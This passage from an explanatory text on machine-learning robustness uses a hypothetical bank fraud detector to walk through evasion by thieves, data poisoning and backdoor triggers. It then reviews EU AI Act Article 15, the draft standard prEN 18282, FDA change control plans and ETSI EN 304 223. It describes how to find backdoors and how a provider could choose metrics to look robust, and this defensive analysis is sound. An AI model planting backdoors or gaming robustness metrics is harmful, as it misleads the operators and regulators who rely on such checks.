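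**Falling back.** An earlier model probably has the same weakness. Blocking every small supermarket purchase would stop the day's 220 frauds but refuse about 91 honest customers for each one. Reviewers who checked a random 1,000 of these purchases would find only about 11 frauds. But suppose 13 of the 16 known frauds involved cards used at several supermarkets within an hour, and 2,000 purchases a day fit this pattern. The bank could ask for a PIN on those purchases. This would stop about 180 frauds a day if the thieves don't know the PINs, and would delay 1,820 honest customers by a few seconds.

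Investigators need the model file, the threshold, the payments, the features the live system calculated for them, and the records of failed attempts. Emergency changes can overwrite some of this evidence, so the system should automatically save a copy before anyone changes a setting. The bank should also suspend routine deletion of old logs.

The bank now checks whether the thieves exploited an existing weakness in the model or planted one. It can rerun the model on the missed frauds, removing one field at a time. If removing an unusual order code raised a payment's fraud probability from 0.7% to 95%, as it would in the earlier backdoor example, investigators would search the training data for that code, then for other payments from the same cards and devices. If no single field has such an effect, simple evasion is more likely, though a backdoor with a more complicated trigger remains possible.

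Evasion can also contaminate the training data, even if attackers don't intend it to. If cardholders overlook a quarter of the 200 extra frauds each day, 50 a day will eventually enter the training data labeled as legitimate. That would add 1,500 false labels a month to the data used to train the next model.

To retrain, the bank starts from a trusted snapshot of the model and dataset that predates the first suspect payment, then adds newer records that it has checked. The 60-day wait for labels helps because no payment made since the thieves changed tactics can have entered the training data with a confirmed label yet. If the investigators find planted records from months earlier, the bank has to use an older snapshot.

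**Retest.** The new model should pass the usual tests, catch recent frauds that the bank kept out of training, and withstand attempts by bank staff to evade it. With only 100 held-out frauds to test on, a small improvement could be luck. The PIN rule should stay in place until the staged release has gone well. The test system must be separate from the live one, as Tay's accidental return shows.

### Updating quickly or checking the data

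Frequent updates make a detector harder to evade, because an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical against detectors that keep changing. But every update also gives attackers a chance to poison the model. The attempts to mislead Gmail's filter, for example, exploited its ability to learn from new reports. Poisoning is more likely to succeed when the operator spends less time checking new data.

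How long to hold data for checking depends on how much drift costs in the meantime. Suppose the bank retrains on quick answers from cardholders instead of waiting 60 days, and is considering holding each month's data for another 14 days to check it. Suppose also that each missed fraud costs $100 and that each month's data has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. A backdoor would let through 500 frauds a day for 60 days and cost $3 million. If the check catches 80% of backdoors, it prevents an expected loss of $24,000 for each month's data.

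| | Quiet month | Thieves have just changed tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Extra frauds missed because of the 14-day wait | 140 | 2,800 |
| Cost of waiting | $14,000 | $280,000 |
| Expected poisoning loss prevented | $24,000 | $24,000 |

The quiet-month figure is based on recall falling by one percentage point a month, as in the earlier retraining example. The bank should wait in a quiet month and update quickly after a change in tactics. But a thief who knows this can start an obvious wave of fraud to rush the bank into training on records he has planted.

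The bank could accept "fraud" labels quickly and hold back "legitimate" ones, because a thief usually wants the detector to become more lenient. But someone could then file false complaints about honest payments at a competitor's shop until the detector starts blocking payments there. Bursztein expects attackers to turn any feedback system against legitimate users.

Automatic checks can also reject the data the bank most needs. One of Nelson and colleagues' defences trains the filter with and without each new message and discards messages that make its results worse. The newly labelled supermarket frauds could fail such a test. If nearly all the small supermarket purchases in the old test set are legitimate, a model that has learned to flag them will raise more false alarms on that set. The bank therefore has to add recent frauds, confirmed by its own investigators, to the test set before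 using it to vet training data.

A good fallback makes the choice easier. The PIN rule stops 180 of the extra 200 frauds a day, so a 14-day wait lets 280 through and costs $28,000 instead of $280,000. That is close to the $24,000 the check is worth, so the bank could reasonably take the time to examine its data, at least until the thieves find a way around the rule.

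## What law and technical standards require

The bank that runs the fraud detector loses money when fraud gets through, so it has its own reasons to test and monitor the system. Other systems mainly harm people who have no say in how those systems are run, such as rejected job applicants. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act therefore requires some operators to deal with most of the causes of wrong output described so far, but it doesn't specify how well they must do so.

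### Which systems Article 15 binds

Article 15 applies only to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups:

| Group | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement | December 2, 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under the laws in Annex I | Medical devices, toys, lifts | August 2, 2028 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are fixed, so they will apply even if the standards are late again.

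A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities get a later deadline instead. An operator who never updates a model keeps the exemption, even though such a model is the kind most likely to suffer from drift.

The fraud detector isn't high-risk. Point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems that judge people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The exception covers only that purpose, so if the bank also used a customer's fraud scores to decide whether to offer a loan, that use would probably be high-risk.

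### The five paragraphs

Paragraph 1 of *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle, but gives no figures. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and places no duty on companies.

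Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

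Paragraph 5 requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". The first four match categories in the NIST taxonomy.

### What the wording leaves unclear

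*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies four general ambiguities. The first is how robustness differs from cybersecurity. The paper interprets the AI Act as using "robustness" for protection against unintended causes and "cybersecurity" for protection against deliberate ones. But the EU's Cybersecurity Act also counts accidents as cyber threats, and a certificate under that law can serve as evidence of compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act.

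The distinction between accidents and attacks matters because the wording is stricter for accidents ("as resilient as possible") than for attacks ("resilient"). Nolte and colleagues suggest the reason is that accidents are mostly within the provider's control. That is reasonable for a software bug but less so for drift, since no provider could have controlled the pandemic that disrupted hospitals' sepsis alerts.

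The second ambiguity arises because the Act regulates whole systems, including their databases, sensors and interfaces, while most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component and then combine the results. This could miss faults in how components interact. For example, if a shop's software sends amounts in cents to a model designed for dollars, each may pass its own tests. The researchers mention such interdependencies as a difficulty.

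The EU AI Act lets providers choose the accuracy metrics for their systems, and researchers often measure robustness as the loss of accuracy on altered inputs. A provider could therefore make a system look more robust by choosing a metric that changes little when inputs are altered. Nolte and colleagues call for research on this "robustness hacking".

The Act doesn't define "lifecycle" or "consistent". A lifecycle might begin at design or only at release. Nolte and colleagues suggest that consistent performance could mean low variance over time, with the acceptable amount depending on the context. Low variance can't be enough by itself, because a detector can be consistently poor. A detector with 60% recall all year would have a standard deviation of zero, while one with 80% recall for ten months and 60% for two would have a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points, even though its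 recall was never lower.

The duty on feedback loops covers systems that "continue to learn", which Nolte and colleagues take to mean online learning. A model retrained monthly may fall outside it, although blocked payments distort its training data in the same way. Nolte and colleagues argue that the general accuracy duty may still require the provider to deal with such loops. The duty on attacks uses the term "model flaws", which has no established meaning in machine learning. They propose reading it as flaws that let someone exploit a weakness specific to AI.

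One suggested test for whether a weakness is specific to AI is to ask whether it would disappear if fixed rules replaced the model. The test gives a clear answer for a backdoor learned from planted payments, because fixed rules don't learn. It works less well for probing, because a thief who tries different amounts to find a model's threshold could find a fixed rule's limit the same way.

Large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are subject to separate rules. Those that pose a "systemic risk" must have adequate cybersecurity, but Nolte and colleagues found no equivalent requirement for robustness against accidents or drift. If a company builds such a model into a high-risk system, Article 15 applies to that system.

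### Should robustness standards depend on the use?

Technical standards are supposed to turn these terms into requirements that a company can check. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that no single requirement will suit every system, and that a robustness claim must specify which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and where it operates. The relevant tests depend on the use, the data and the model. For the fraud detector, the claim might be that recall stays above 75% for 60 days after thieves adopt a tactic absent from the training data. Blurred photographs would be useless for testing that claim but could be essential for testing a medical scanner.

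The paper proposes standards in several layers, so that general rules can lead to tests suited to each context. It says the standards planned so far lack this detail because they aim to cover all sectors. The proposal fits the evidence that defences against evasion that are robust to one kind of change are often not robust to others. Its main drawback is the time it would take, because the general standards are already late. Detailed tests also go out of date faster, and Nolte and colleagues warn that standards can fall behind the technology.

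### The draft cybersecurity standard

In May 2026, CEN, one of the European standards bodies working on the Act, submitted a draft for paragraph 5 to public enquiry. The draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), or prEN 18282, sets out the provider's tasks in order: describe the system's circumstances, identify its vulnerabilities and then the threats, determine the risks, choose measures, test them and document the results.

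The draft has a separate clause for each of the five problems in paragraph 5, and divides each clause into the same five steps. For data poisoning, the bank might fill in the steps like this:

| Step | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Limit how many training records come from one card |
| Detect | Search for groups of unusual records with something in common |
| Respond | Stop the next release and use fixed rules where needed |
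| Resolve | Delete the planted records and train again |
| Control | Require confirmation of large payments, whatever their score |

The last step is control, which is needed because some attacks will succeed. The draft defines a control as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of attacks over time.

Its testing clauses cover resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and combined exercises in which testers act as attackers. They include sections on what the attacker is assumed to know, which events in the system's life should trigger a test, and acceptance criteria. Those are the right subjects, because a useless defence can look strong when it is tested against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

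The draft states that "it is not possible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks". If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because many published defences have failed, but two providers could follow the standard and end up with very different levels of protection.

The draft's definitions affect what a provider will test. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which describes an altered photograph better than a thief choosing a different shop to avoid detection. Its definition of model evasion is broader and covers any attack that makes the system behave incorrectly on particular inputs. The draft does not cover ordinary IT security, so a provider could follow all of it and still install a malicious software package that steals its passwords,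 unless it also followed conventional security standards.

The German enquiry ran until July 15, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a listing by DIN, Germany's standards body. The Lithuanian enquiry ended a day earlier. CEN doesn't appear to have announced the outcome. According to Lithuania's listing, a CEN formal vote follows the enquiry, and an entry from June gives January 12, 2027 as the CEN publication date. That date may slip, since the draft reached the enquiry more than eight months late.

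A published standard gains its full legal effect only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements. The first standard to reach this stage was EN 18286, on quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) says that following it creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17, so compliance doesn't establish that a system is accurate or secure enough for Article 15.

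### The missing robustness standard

The standard for accuracy and robustness is further behind. CEN originally planned to cover both in Part 2 of the prEN 18229 series. By July 2026, however, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed parts on logging, transparency (now Part 2) and human oversight, but none on accuracy or robustness.

CEN seems to have moved accuracy and robustness into two new parts. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a German project for Part 4, on accuracy, that began on August 4, 2026. The DIN project for Part 5, on robustness, began the same day. One DIN entry still calls Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness", although its summary describes transparency.

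The first deadline falls 16 months after the start of the German projects. In that time the committee has to finish the drafts, hold enquiries, deal with comments and publish, and the Commission has to cite the results. For comparison, CEN's plan for prEN 18282 allows about eight months from enquiry to publication alone. Providers may therefore have to comply with the robustness duty before a standard explains it. In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers a non-binding guide to robustness.

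In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are made. This matters because the committees that write the standards decide much of what the Act means in practice.

### Approving updates in advance

American regulators have dealt more directly with the question of retraining. Normally, the maker of a medical device needs new clearance or approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If this applied to every retraining, a hospital could be left with an outdated model while the maker waited. The FDA therefore lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the original device. The plan has three parts:

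1. A description of the changes the maker intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results a new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol deals with the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised a plan for updating a medical model, the maker can release updates that follow the plan without a new submission. For example, a plan for a sepsis model might allow yearly retraining on recent patient data, provided that each version detects at least 80% of cases and raises no more false alarms than the last.

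Such a plan works best for changes that the maker can foresee. In 2020, a sepsis model might have needed a COVID-19 test result as a new input. No plan written in 2019 would have listed that input, so the maker would have needed a new review at a time when speed was especially important.

Delayed labels create another gap. Suppose the fraud detector had a similar plan requiring at least 78% recall on the newest confirmed labels. Thirty days after the thieves changed tactics, those labels would still describe transactions made 30 days before the change. The next version could pass with 80% recall while catching only 60% of current fraud.

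The AI Act contains a shorter version of the same idea. Under Article 43(4), changes that a provider planned and documented at the initial assessment don't count as a "substantial modification", so they don't require a new assessment. Like the rule on feedback loops, this one refers to systems that continue to learn after release, and it is unclear whether that includes a model retrained monthly.

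ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and related technologies, has finalised EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems in general. Its 13 principles cover design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life, and it divides responsibilities among developers, system operators and those who control the data. Developers should treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests. Operators should check their logs for unexpected behaviour, including signs of drift or poisoning.

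| | AI Act, Article 15 | FDA change control plan | ETSI EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | High-risk systems | Medical devices whose makers choose to submit a plan | AI systems in general |
| Legal force | Binding from 2027 or 2028 | Binding on the maker once authorised | Voluntary |
| Main concern | Accuracy, accidents and attacks | Safe updates | Security |
| Who sets the pass mark | The provider, guided by standards | The maker, with the FDA's agreement | The organisation that uses it |

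The FDA's approach makes it clearest whether a particular update is acceptable, because a regulator has agreed to the test beforehand. But it requires experts to review each plan, which would be hard to extend to every recruitment program and credit model in Europe. ETSI's standard is easier to adopt widely, but following it doesn't show that a model is accurate.

### If the fraud detector were high-risk

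Suppose the Act did treat the fraud detector as high-risk, and the bank were both its provider and its user. Thieves start imitating supermarket shoppers, and recall falls from 80% to 60%. Whether the declared accuracy is still correct depends on what the bank declared:

| Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.86% | 99.84% |
| Precision | 40% | 33% |
| Recall | 80% | 60% |

If the instructions gave only the first figure, that figure would be off by just 0.02 percentage points, even though the bank was missing twice as many frauds. Paragraph 3 requires the "relevant" metrics but doesn't name any, though an authority could argue that recall is one of them.

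The bank would also have to decide whether paragraph 4 or paragraph 5 applied. The thieves chose these purchases to get past the detector, which suggests an attack. But at first the bank couldn't tell an attack from drift. The bank would be safest meeting both standards, by making the system as resilient as possible and adding measures specifically against evasion.

Other articles add duties once the system is in use. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system's performance, and Article 20 requires the provider to take corrective action as soon as it has reason to think that the system no longer complies. Neither sets a deadline for noticing the problem, so two banks could both say that they were monitoring even if one noticed much later than the other. A bank that texted cardholders could find out within days, while a bank that relied on confirmed labels would miss 12,000 additional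 frauds before it received the first label from after the change.

Finally, the texts don't specify how much recovery is enough. In the earlier example, the bank asks for a PIN on suspicious patterns of supermarket purchases, which stops about 180 of the 200 extra frauds a day. The model's recall is still 60%, but with the PIN rule it stops about 780 of 1,000 frauds. Since the Act regulates systems, the bank could argue that it has restored performance to 78%, two points below the original level. An authority could reply that the model is a component with its own vulnerability, and that thieves may soon find a way around the PIN. Article 15 doesn't specify whether 78% is close enough to 80% to be "consistent", or whether 80% was "appropriate" in the first place.
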